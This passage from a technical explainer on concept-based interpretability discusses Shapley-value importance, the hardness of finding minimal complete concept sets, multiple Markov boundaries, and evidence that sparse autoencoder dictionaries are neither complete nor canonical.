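where η is the completeness score, the sum runs over all subsets S of C that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S.

In words, imagine adding the concepts one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a concept is how much it raises completeness when its turn comes, averaged over all orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i. The three-concept example has six orders:

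| Order | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a, c, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| c, a, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A cut-off at 0.35 deletes both duplicates and leaves only c, so completeness falls from 1 to 0.4. No cut-off produces {a, c} or {b, c}, because a and b have the same value.

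This follows from the conditions that Yeh and colleagues place on the score. The values must add up to the completeness of the whole set, and interchangeable concepts must get equal values. Duplicates therefore share the credit. With ten copies of a, each would get 0.06, so the most useful concept in the set would look the least important.

A value of exactly zero justifies deleting a concept if adding concepts never lowers completeness, because the concept then adds nothing to any subset. But values estimated from trained readouts are rarely exactly zero.

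The values for the film reviews also show that one concept can contribute more to completeness than another while affecting the output less. The harsh-criticism direction has a value of 0.280. The second negative direction, with words like "not" and "doesn't", has a value of 0.306, although adding its snippets to reviews lowered the model's score much less. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second direction may detect mildly negative sentences that the first misses. The four values should add up to the completeness score of 0.97 but total 0.901, possibly because of estimation errors.

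An exact calculation requires the completeness of every subset of concepts. A set of 53 concepts has 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, subsets. At one second per subset, the calculation would take about 285 million years, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample.

Niedermayer and colleagues propose using Shapley values to choose which concepts to prune. They consider exact calculation feasible for fewer than about 15 concepts, but they used random sampling with 1,024 iterations for all three of their computer-network models, including the congestion control model, whose 8 concepts have only 256 subsets. Their rankings depended on how they measured completeness. For the attack detector, "low-and-slow attack indicators" came first when the score covered all the variance in the layer, but "high request rates" rose considerably when it covered only the main components.

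Importance scores therefore rank concepts but don't show that a set is minimal. The ranking is still useful for choosing the order in which to delete concepts one at a time. In the example, one would delete a or b first because they have the lowest scores, and then find that the other has to stay.

### Searching for the smallest set

An inclusion-minimal set may still be larger than a minimum-size one. Confirming that a complete set has the minimum size requires ruling out all smaller sets. A search can test single concepts first, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on, stopping at the first complete set. With 53 concepts, this takes at most 24,857 tests if some group of three is complete, but could take about 25 billion if the smallest complete set has ten concepts.

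No known method avoids this explosion in every case, because the problem is at least as hard as set cover, which is NP-complete. An example of set cover is taking a list of people and some groups they belong to, and finding the fewest groups that together include everyone.

Any set cover problem can be turned into a search for the smallest complete concept set. Each group becomes a concept, and each person becomes an input with the output "yes", in which the concepts present are the groups that person belongs to. One more input has no concepts present and the output "no". A set of concepts distinguishes every "yes" input from the "no" input exactly when each person belongs to at least one chosen group. A fast method for finding the smallest complete concept set would therefore also solve set cover quickly. This search is hard even when the list of inputs is short and checking a set on it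 is easy, whereas Simas's hardness result concerned checking a set on all possible inputs.

Practical methods usually add concepts greedily instead. If they rank concepts only by how well each predicts the label, they may choose redundant ones, such as "has red breast" and "has red chest". *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore favours concepts that share a lot of information with the label and penalises those that share information with concepts already chosen. This selection needs no training, and its computation grows only with the square of the number of concepts. But it can't guarantee completeness or minimality, and it would overlook concepts that are informative only in combination, as when the label depends on whether an even or odd number of them are present.

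### How small a set can get

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, looked for small sets of attributes that distinguish the 200 bird species in CUB-200. A language model wrote the candidate attributes, and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, rated how well each matched a photo. They first learned a chosen number of directions that separated the species and resembled CLIP's vectors for text, then replaced each direction with the nearest candidate. The table compares the accuracy of these sets with that of human-designed attributes, which CLIP also rated.

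| Number of attributes | Found by the search | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.67% | 12.64% |
| 16 | 48.55% | 26.41% |
| 32 | 60.27% | 28.69% |
| 312 | 65.17% | 52.60% |

Accuracy fell by about five percentage points when the searched set shrank from 312 attributes to 32, and by almost 29 when it shrank from 32 to 8. The comparison with human-written attributes is probably unfair for the smaller sets, because Yan and colleagues selected those attributes by their total confidence over all photos, which favours properties that many birds share over ones that tell species apart.

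Yan and colleagues also tried phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, these classified the birds as well as the language model's attributes did. Halving the number made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy dropped sharply. They suggest that the random phrases work in large numbers because CLIP's vectors for them are nearly orthogonal. CLIP represents an image by 512 numbers, so 512 such phrases preserve almost all the information, whatever they mean.

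Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and one picks k concept vectors at random. Let f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b be any linear function of the activation, such as a class score. The expected squared error E(k) of the best linear readout of the k concept scores then satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. With d = 512, the bound halves at 256 random concepts and reaches zero at 512. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose them well.

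Learned concept layers have a similar problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that many recent bottleneck models compute concept scores with one matrix and class scores with another. The two matrices multiply into one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier regardless of the concept names. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photos in 100 classes, even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

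Tapli and colleagues then made the step from image features to concept scores non-linear. Replacing relevant concepts with random words now lowered accuracy by about 25 points, though it was still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Even with relevant concepts, the non-linear model reached only 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for a linear classifier trained directly on the image features.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to spot irrelevant concepts before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low if a few concepts dominate and can reach at most about 4.61. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. For the bird photos, the gap between relevant concepts and Roman law terms was much smaller, 4.31 against 4.49. Preliminary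 experiments suggest that the measure can identify concepts to remove, but the researchers warn that no single threshold works for every image-and-text model.

Random text can do well even without a bottleneck. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), adding random words and characters to CLIP's prompts worked as well as adding class descriptions written by a language model. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses such random phrases as a control for the concepts it selects.

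*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a small concept set from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A separate classifier, the teacher, is trained on the same image features. In each round, the method fits the teacher's outputs with a weighted sum of the latents chosen so far, then adds the latent that best matches the remaining error. An exact duplicate of a chosen latent scores zero, because the fit has already used everything the duplicate could contribute. To limit the candidates, the method considers only latents active in image regions that the teacher uses and the current set neglects.

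On five of six image datasets, the chosen sets were 16 to 60 times smaller than those used by a linear classifier on the full dictionary. On three datasets with 10 to 20 classes, at most 27 latents were enough to reach 90% of the complete chosen set's accuracy. For news articles, about 94 latents gave 90.36% accuracy, compared with 90.42% for 31,477 latents.

Skin lesions were the exception, where reaching 90% of the final accuracy took 135 latents and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher.

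Averaged over the image datasets, the full method chose 145 latents and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy, while random selection used 231 and came within 2.1 points. Careful selection clearly helps, but much of the reduction seems achievable just by stopping early. The method also never removes a latent that later additions have made unnecessary, so sequential deletion might shrink its sets further.

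The number of concepts needed can also vary from image to image. Stammer and colleagues trained the final predictor to work with any number of latents, taken in the order they were selected. Its confidence was over 90% for an image of a gorilla after two latents, but took 14 latents to reach 95% for a polar bear.

### When redundancy helps the reader

Small sets are easier to check. Yan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to inspect thousands of attributes by hand, while Stammer and colleagues argue that people can check a few dozen names. Duplicate concepts also make corrections harder, because someone who changes the score of one copy may have to change the others too.

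Keeping some redundant concepts can help because images differ in what they show. For example, if "striped" and "upright mane" nearly always occur together, pruning may delete "upright mane". But in a photo where a bush hides most of the animal's body, the mane may be the only feature a reader can verify. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a strict limit on the total number of concepts may exclude important ones. In their example images, the model of Yan and colleagues based its decisions on concepts that did not match the picture, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute partly to the model's small vocabulary.

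Redundant concepts can also reveal errors. If the score for "striped" is high and the score for "upright mane" is low, a reader has reason to look more closely at the photo. A wrong score might go unnoticed if the explanation used only "striped".

As a compromise, *ReCBM* (2026) looks for a compact set that preserves both prediction accuracy and the ability to reconstruct the other concepts. It ranks a concept highly if the prediction is sensitive to it and the other concepts can't easily replace it. Two duplicates would both rank low, much as they do with Shapley values, but the search also tests the set as a whole, which should reveal if both are missing. An assessor could then test the compact set and still show readers the other concepts, marked as reconstructed.

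## Why different minimal sets can be equally complete

Deleting concepts from the same candidate set in a different order can leave a different minimal set that is just as complete. This may happen because of how the concept vectors are arranged in the layer, or because of which concepts occur together in the data. Someone given only one of these sets can't tell from its completeness score that the others exist.

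### One output, three explanations

For example, suppose a layer's activation is two numbers and the model's output is their sum, which is the inner product of the activation with the output direction (1, 1). The layer has three concept vectors, a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1). Any two of them span the plane, so each pair has a weighted sum equal to the output direction. The last column of the table applies each pair's weights to the scores of the activation (2, 1), which are 2 on a, 2 on b and 1 on c.

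| Set | Output direction | Output for the activation (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | a + c | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| {a, b} | 0.25a + 1.25b | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 |
| {b, c} | 1.67b − 0.33c | 3.33 − 0.33 = 3 |

Each set has a completeness of 1 and falls below 1 if it loses a member. But c contributes positively to the output in {a, c} and negatively in {b, c}. If c stood for "necktie", an engineer using {a, c} would report that neckties raise the output, while one using {b, c} would report that they lower it. The sign changes because b has a large second coordinate. Matching the first coordinate with {b, c} takes 1.67b, which is (1, 1.33), so c has to be subtracted to remove the extra 0.33 from the second coordinate.

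We can choose different vectors for the set, but once they are chosen, each point has only one possible set of weights. If two different weighted sums of a and b gave the same point, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum equal to zero whose weights aren't all zero, and linear independence rules that out. The argument holds even when the vectors aren't at right angles, and Vielhaben and colleagues use it to split every activation uniquely among concepts at arbitrary angles to one another.

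The number of possible minimal sets grows quickly. Suppose n vectors in r dimensions are in general position, meaning that any r of them are linearly independent. Then every choice of r vectors is a minimal generating set, and there are n! / (r!(n − r)!) such choices. There are 3 minimal sets for three vectors in a plane, 252 for ten vectors in five dimensions, and about 47 trillion for 50 vectors in 20 dimensions.

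Exact dependence is rare in labelled sets, but near-dependence can also produce several minimal sets if completeness slightly below 1 is acceptable. If b is tilted slightly out of the plane, to (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), and the output direction is (1, 1, 0), the three vectors are linearly independent and {a, c} is the only pair that reproduces the output exactly. But on the weight-based score, {a, b} reaches 0.992 and {b, c} reaches 0.986, while no single vector scores above 0.971. At a threshold of 0.98, all three pairs are complete and inclusion-minimal.

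At a threshold of 0.95, b alone would be enough, because it is only about 10 degrees from the output direction. So loosening the threshold can create alternative minimal sets, and loosening it further can make a single vector the obvious choice.

### Markov boundaries

The statistical counterpart of a minimal complete set is a Markov boundary. Let T be the model's output, which is the quantity to predict. A set of concepts is a Markov blanket of T if the other candidate concepts add no information about T once those in the set are known. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that stops being one if it loses any member.

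Suppose a complete set must determine the output without error, and any readout is allowed. If the candidate concepts together determine the output, then the output's Markov boundaries among them are exactly the inclusion-minimal complete sets. A candidate list that lacks an important concept also has a Markov boundary, so finding one doesn't show that the list was complete.

Whether there is only one boundary depends on the intersection property. Write T ⊥ X | Y for "X adds no information about T for someone who knows Y". The property is that

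T ⊥ X | Y and T ⊥ Y | X together imply T ⊥ (X, Y)

for all groups of concepts X and Y, including when one already knows some further concepts. In words, if X adds nothing to Y and Y adds nothing to X, then neither contains any information about T.

Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, include a short proof that this property allows only one Markov boundary. Suppose there were two. Each would make the other superfluous, so by the intersection property neither would contain any information about T, and neither could be a boundary. (If the two share members, the same argument applies to the members they don't share.)

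Duplicate concepts violate the property. If beards and neckties always appear together, neither concept adds anything to the other, yet each may predict the output perfectly on its own.

The best-known guarantee is strict positivity, which means that every combination of values has a probability above zero. Boege (2025) notes in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Strict positivity fails whenever concepts determine a classifier's output, because each combination of concepts then occurs with only one output.

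Boege describes a weaker condition that involves only the concepts. It uses a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between two dots if those values ever occur together. If every dot can be reached from every other along the lines, the intersection property holds for X and Y, whatever T is. For two yes-or-no concepts, the dots are disconnected only if the concepts always agree or always disagree. This is consistent with Simas's theorem that there is exactly one inclusion-minimal complete set if every combination of inputs occurs.

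In the earlier portrait example, beards and neckties go together in 95% of photos, and all four combinations occur. So the only Markov boundary is {necktie}, which is the concept the classifier uses. But if we tolerate a 5% error, {beard} is also complete, and there are again two complete sets. The theorem is about exact independence, while a completeness threshold allows approximate independence. Small samples make it even harder to tell the two sets apart. In a random sample of 20 of these photos, there is a 36% chance that beards and neckties go together in all of them.

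### Concepts with the same information

Two concepts can be interchangeable for predicting the output without being duplicates. Suppose people in a photo collection wear a necktie exactly when they wear a jacket, but in any combination of colours. If the classifier responds only to whether there is a necktie, the presence of a jacket predicts its output perfectly, even though the necktie's colour can't be inferred from the jacket's.

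*Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) uses the term "equivalent information" for two groups of variables that both contain information about T, where neither group adds any once the other is known. The intersection property holds if and only if there are no such groups. In the paper's example, A is equivalent to C, B is equivalent to D and E together, and F has no substitute. T therefore has four Markov boundaries: {A, B, F}, {C, B, F}, {A, D, E, F} and {C, D, E, F}. Choosing the smallest would eliminate the two with four members but still leave a choice between A and C.

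Biologists looking for small groups of genes whose activity predicts a disease found different groups in different studies, and these groups predicted it about equally well. Some researchers blamed small samples. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) gives an example in which more data would not help. Two genes, A and B, have the same information about the disease, although neither determines the other. With a third gene C, both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries, meaning minimal sets that contain all the available information about the disease. This remains true even with unlimited data. Of A and B, only A is a cause of the disease, so a researcher who stops at {B, C} would study B instead of A.

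They developed an algorithm called TIE* to find all the boundaries. It finds one Markov boundary, removes some variables from the data, searches again, and keeps the new set if it predicts as well as the original. In simulated data with 72 known boundaries, TIE* found all 72, whether there were 30 variables or 1,000. A simpler method, which deletes every variable found so far before searching again, found only one boundary because all the others shared a variable with it.

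Statnikov and Aliferis also generated data that closely imitated real gene measurements, with between 300 and 30,000 samples. The number of equally predictive sets fell as the number of samples grew, but from 4,500 samples onwards it stayed between 160 and 644. They conclude that small samples cause some of the multiplicity and that the rest comes from how the genes are related. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues write in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (2013) that data with several Markov boundaries are common in practice. They compare TIE* with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 datasets from different fields.

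The same algorithm could search for equivalent concept sets, with concept scores in place of genes and the model's output in place of the disease. But there may be too many sets to list. Twenty separate pairs of interchangeable concepts give 2²⁰, or more than a million, equivalent sets. Listing which concepts can replace which is more practical.

The concepts common to all minimal complete sets are useful to know and easy to compute. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) illustrates that the variables common to all Markov boundaries are the "strongly relevant" ones, which have information that all the others together lack. To find such concepts, one drops each concept from the full list in turn, as in pruning, but always puts it back. If completeness falls below the threshold without a concept, every complete set drawn from that list contains it. Otherwise, some minimal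 complete set omits it. In the six-variable example, the only shared concept is F. For a, b and c in the plane, no concept is shared, because any one of the three can be dropped.

A boundary is also easier to find when it is the only one. For strictly positive distributions, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) prove that simple backward elimination can find the smallest set of features for an optimal classifier in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result because there is only one boundary to reach.

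Jiang and colleagues connect the statistics with the geometry by replacing independence with partial orthogonality. Two vectors count as independent given a set if their residuals after projection onto the span of that set are orthogonal. The intersection property then holds for linearly independent vectors, so each vector has exactly one Markov boundary. When there are more vectors than dimensions, a vector may have several. For example, each of the three pairs from a, b and c is a Markov boundary of the output direction (1, 1).

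All boundaries of a target vector provably give the same projection of it. Equivalent sets therefore capture the same amount of the target and differ only in which concepts account for it.

Jiang and colleagues apply this to the vectors that CLIP assigns to words. They expect the vector for "eggplant" to have little in common with those of other words once the contributions of "purple" and "vegetable" are removed. But exact boundaries are impractical here, because there are far more words than dimensions and every accidental overlap counts as dependence. They therefore require only that the cosine similarities between the residuals average zero. This condition tolerates noisy vectors, but it is much weaker than independence from each of the other words, because large positive and negative similarities can cancel out in the average.

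### Vectors that change with the examples

Minimal sets can also differ because the concept vectors themselves differ. Two engineers who collect different photos for the same list of concepts get different vectors, and may end up with different sets after pruning.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied how a vector picks up other concepts. They created synthetic images of objects with controlled properties such as colour, shape and texture, and trained a model on each of three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, triangles were the only red objects. In the third, red and triangle occurred only together.

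They fitted several vectors for each concept and averaged the cosine similarities. When all combinations were equally likely, the vectors for red and triangle had no positive similarity. When only triangles were red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, their vectors were nearly as similar as vectors fitted repeatedly for the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities, so a vector for red also partly represents "not blue" and "not green".

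Even the slight overlap produced misleading results in the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues. Nicolson and colleagues applied the test to the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the model trained on all combinations, only the vectors for stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers. In the model trained on data where triangles were the only red objects, red had high scores too. That model made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it uses red. The lack of errors shows that the model doesn't need red, but red could still raise its confidence a little.

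Results from different layers can also contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the concept vectors for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in the penultimate layer tested but not in earlier layers.

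This is partly because the same change before a step between layers may have different effects on different inputs. ReLU, a common step, replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 before ReLU raises the result by 1 if the number was 3, but leaves it at 0 if the number was −2. No fixed addition after ReLU can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting vectors in several layers and checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities.

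Penalising overlap between vectors, as Erogullari and colleagues did for the portrait attributes, can make the vectors for red and triangle orthogonal. But if the two concepts always occur together, the same images serve as examples for both, and no fitting rule can determine which direction is "red". That would require new images that show one concept without the other, such as blue triangles.

### Directions that write and directions that read

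Adding a concept to an activation and measuring it there usually require different vectors. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes the encoding direction, which the network adds to the activation when a concept is present, from the decoding direction, whose inner product with the activation recovers how strongly the concept is present.

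Suppose a network represents two concepts along the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) is 1.25a + 1.25b, so each concept is present with strength 1.25. The inner product of the activation with a is 2, which is too high because b also points partly along a. The correct decoding direction for the first concept is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to b and gives 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If the network instead represented the second concept along a direction at right angles to a, the decoding direction for the first concept would be a. The direction for reading a concept therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set.

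This distinction also affects how much of the output is attributed to each concept within a single set. Concept a adds 1.25 to the output through its encoding direction, and b adds 1.75. The earlier table gave 0.5 and 2.5 for {a, b} because it used a and b to read the activation. Both calculations add up to 3, and both have unique weights. The two calculations give the same contributions only if the vectors are orthogonal, so an explanation should specify which one it uses.

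According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, the usual linear classifier approximates a decoding direction, while the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept estimates an encoding direction. They point out that many methods use decoding directions where encoding directions would fit better. For example, the sensitivity test moves the activation along the concept vector to simulate a stronger presence of the concept.

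Their own method learns both directions without labels. It groups activations by direction to find the decoding directions, estimates the encoding directions from these, and uses the network's weights to favour directions that affect its predictions. They report that, on synthetic data, it recovered the known pairs where earlier methods failed. This is encouraging, but a real network could still have more than one such set of pairs.

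### Conditions that would leave only one set

Several mathematical conditions narrow the choice among equally complete minimal sets, and some leave only one. Each depends on an assumption about the network or the data that may be false.

Requiring the concept vectors to be orthogonal selects {a, c} from the three pairs in the plane. But if the vectors don't have to come from a fixed list, rotating {a, c} by any angle within the plane gives another orthogonal pair, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

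Orthogonality can also distort the concepts. In their comparison of discovery methods, Vielhaben and colleagues also painted over the image regions of one concept after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far accuracy fell. The two orthogonal methods were principal component analysis and a version of sparse subspace clustering that rotated each subspace until it was at right angles to those before it. With both, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, so only one concept appeared relevant. In a photo of a golden retriever, neither method separated the head from the fur, while the unconstrained clustering did.

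The plane example suggests how this can happen. The orthogonal variant of the clustering method starts with the concept that adds most to the score. Here that is b, which adds 0.98. The only direction at right angles to b is (0.8, −0.6). The output direction is 1.4b plus 0.2 times that direction, so b accounts for 98% of its squared length. Whatever the concepts share is credited to the first one chosen, so the others can add very little.

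This is consistent with Erogullari and colleagues, who made labelled concept vectors orthogonal with little loss of accuracy. They used labels to tie each vector to its own concept, and they measured whether the vectors still detected those concepts, not how the model's output divided among them.

Singular value decomposition constrains the directions more than orthogonality alone does. For centred activations, it gives the same directions as principal component analysis, and they are unique, apart from signs, as long as the activations don't vary equally along any two of them. But these directions may not match the concepts. Suppose two independent concepts vary equally and the network represents them along directions a and b. The decomposition returns one direction halfway between a and b and another at right angles to it, so neither matches a concept. Both directions would also change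 if one concept varied more in a new photo collection, even with the same network. Doumanoglou and colleagues add that these methods can't represent concepts that don't affect the variance.

Sparsity assumes that only a few concepts are present in each input. A theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad from 2003 makes this precise with the spark of a set of vectors, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset. If an activation is a weighted sum of k vectors and

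k < spark / 2

then no other weighted sum of k or fewer vectors from the set gives the same activation. The proof is short. Subtracting two different sums of at most k vectors would give a linear dependence among at most 2k vectors, but there is none among fewer vectors than the spark.

Ten vectors in general position in five dimensions have a spark of 6, so the guarantee covers activations with at most two concepts. If two of the vectors are parallel, the spark drops to 2 and the guarantee doesn't cover even a single concept. Red and triangle are close to this case when they always occur together. The theorem also assumes that the list of vectors is already known, so it doesn't determine which vectors should be on the list. Dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders can differ between training runs.

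Statistical independence can determine the vectors themselves. If an activation is a weighted sum of linearly independent vectors, and the weights are statistically independent with at most one normally distributed, then by a standard theorem, independent component analysis can recover the vectors up to their order and scale. Two independent normal weights with the same variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so their distribution can't identify the original directions. A larger problem is that the concepts people care about are often not independent, as Schwalbe notes. Beards and neckties would violate the assumption, so a method that enforced it would have to return something else.

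Interventions work even when the concepts aren't independent in the original data, because they create the missing combinations. If an editor removes the necktie from a portrait and leaves the beard, we can tell from the output which of the two the classifier uses. In the gene example of Statnikov and Aliferis, changing A would affect the disease but changing B would not.

This assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. That is feasible for "red" and "triangle" in synthetic images, harder for "smiling" and "high cheekbones", and impossible for "has red breast" and "has red chest". The edited images must also be realistic enough for the network to process them normally. Intervening on the activation instead of the image avoids the need to edit images, but it requires knowing the right encoding direction, which is part of what one is trying to find.

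The remaining option is to fix the vocabulary in advance. If people have names for a and c but not for b, the choice in the plane disappears. But another group of people might have a name for b, and the choice returns if the vocabulary contains both "beard" and "necktie". A rule can break such ties, for example by preferring the concept that is easier to label, but it makes the result unique only by convention and gives no evidence about the network. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that pushing explanations of a trained model towards familiar concepts may make the model look more interpretable than it is.

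### When the choice of set matters

For prediction alone, the choice between equivalent sets doesn't matter, because they make the same predictions. If "beard" and "necktie" work equally well on all the inputs a system will ever receive, its owner can use whichever is easier to label. Statnikov and Aliferis see a practical benefit in having several equivalent gene sets, because a developer could get a new diagnostic test approved by showing that it is equivalent to one already validated.

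Attribution is different because it assigns credit to particular concepts. Suppose a person asks whether a necktie counted for or against them. In the plane example, {a, c} and {b, c} give opposite answers, and {a, b} does not include neckties. The opposite answers don't strictly contradict each other, because {a, c} gives the effect of raising c while the score on a is held constant, and {b, c} gives the effect while the score on b is held constant. An explanation that doesn't state which score is held constant is misleading even if its completeness is 1.

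Editing a model can go wrong in the same way. An engineer might set the weight of c in the readout to zero to remove its influence. For the activation (2, 1), this lowers the output from 3 to 2 if the concept set is {a, c}, but raises it to 3.33 if the set is {b, c}. If the concept is only a proxy, as "beard" was for neckties, the edit may have no effect.

The risk is greatest in an audit, because an auditor often wants to know that a model does not use some concept. The concept's absence from a minimal complete set is poor evidence of this, since an equivalent concept may have replaced it. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's ethnicity in a city where postcode predicts ethnicity almost perfectly. A set with "postcode" could be as complete as one with "ethnicity", and a lender who knows of both could publish the less damaging one. The auditor can add "ethnicity" to the candidates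 and check whether it can replace anything in the published set. If it can, the auditor can then test applications in which postcode and ethnicity don't match.

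## Letting the model supply the concepts: evidence from sparse autoencoders

An auditor can check whether "ethnicity" could replace "postcode" only after thinking of ethnicity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need anyone to think of the concepts first, because it learns its dictionary of directions from the model's own activations. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain every concept the model uses, so that people would only have to name the entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Such a list might make it possible to verify a claim like "this model will never lie".

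The sparse autoencoder dictionaries that researchers have examined in detail fall short of being complete and minimal. Larger ones contain concepts that smaller ones lack, but they also merge concepts, leave gaps in them, and differ from one training run to the next.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let a be the activation Φ(x). The encoder computes one number for each latent, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from these numbers:

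z = σ(E a + e)

â = D z + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are constant offsets, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The number zᵢ is the value of latent i, and column i of D is its direction, so the reconstruction â is a weighted sum of directions plus an offset. (The names clash with those of Doumanoglou and colleagues. The columns of an SAE's decoder play the part of their encoding directions, and the rows of its encoder play the part of their decoding directions.) Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the average of

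|a − â|² + λ S(z)

over a large number of activations.

The first term is the squared length of the residual, and it pushes the dictionary towards completeness in the strict sense, with the whole activation as the target. The second term encourages economy. S(z) grows with the number of active latents or the sum of their values, and λ sets how much economy matters relative to accuracy.

The sparsity penalty applies only to each input separately. A dictionary of 100,000 latents with 40 active per input has about the same penalty as a dictionary of 1,000 with 40 active, if the activation values are similar. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary in advance, and nothing in the loss makes it smaller. SAE training therefore doesn't look for an inclusion-minimal or minimum-size set.

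SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The classic version uses the sum of the latent values for S. This version has to keep every direction at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values for each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set any value below it to zero.

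### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary twice as large as the one before, and also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

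Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. There are too many combinations to try, so latents were sorted by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding latents below this threshold tended to lower the error, while adding those above it tended to raise it.

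Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was higher than when it was inactive, at 3.29 rather than 2.70. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary was missing the phrase, not just describing it more coarsely.

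The table shows that the larger dictionaries were also incomplete. Its last column measures how replacing the activation with its reconstruction affects GPT-2's predictions. A value of 100% means no harm, and 0% means as much harm as replacing every activation with the average one.

| Latents | Active per input | Reconstruction error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
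| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger cut the error by more than half, but each fourfold increase helped less than the one before. The reconstruction looks better when measured by the model's predictions, with 97% of the loss recovered. But the baseline for that figure, replacing a whole layer with its average, does so much damage that even a crude reconstruction recovers most of the loss, so the dictionary may still miss a lot in the last 3%.

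### What larger dictionaries leave out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE error, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They fitted linear maps from activations to the errors of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On new activations, these maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, whereas they would have explained none if the errors were random noise.

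The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as we would expect if it consisted of concepts that had no latent yet. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance across dictionaries of very different sizes, provided the number of active latents per input was similar. If this trend continues, no dictionary, however large, will be complete for the activation at that level of sparsity.

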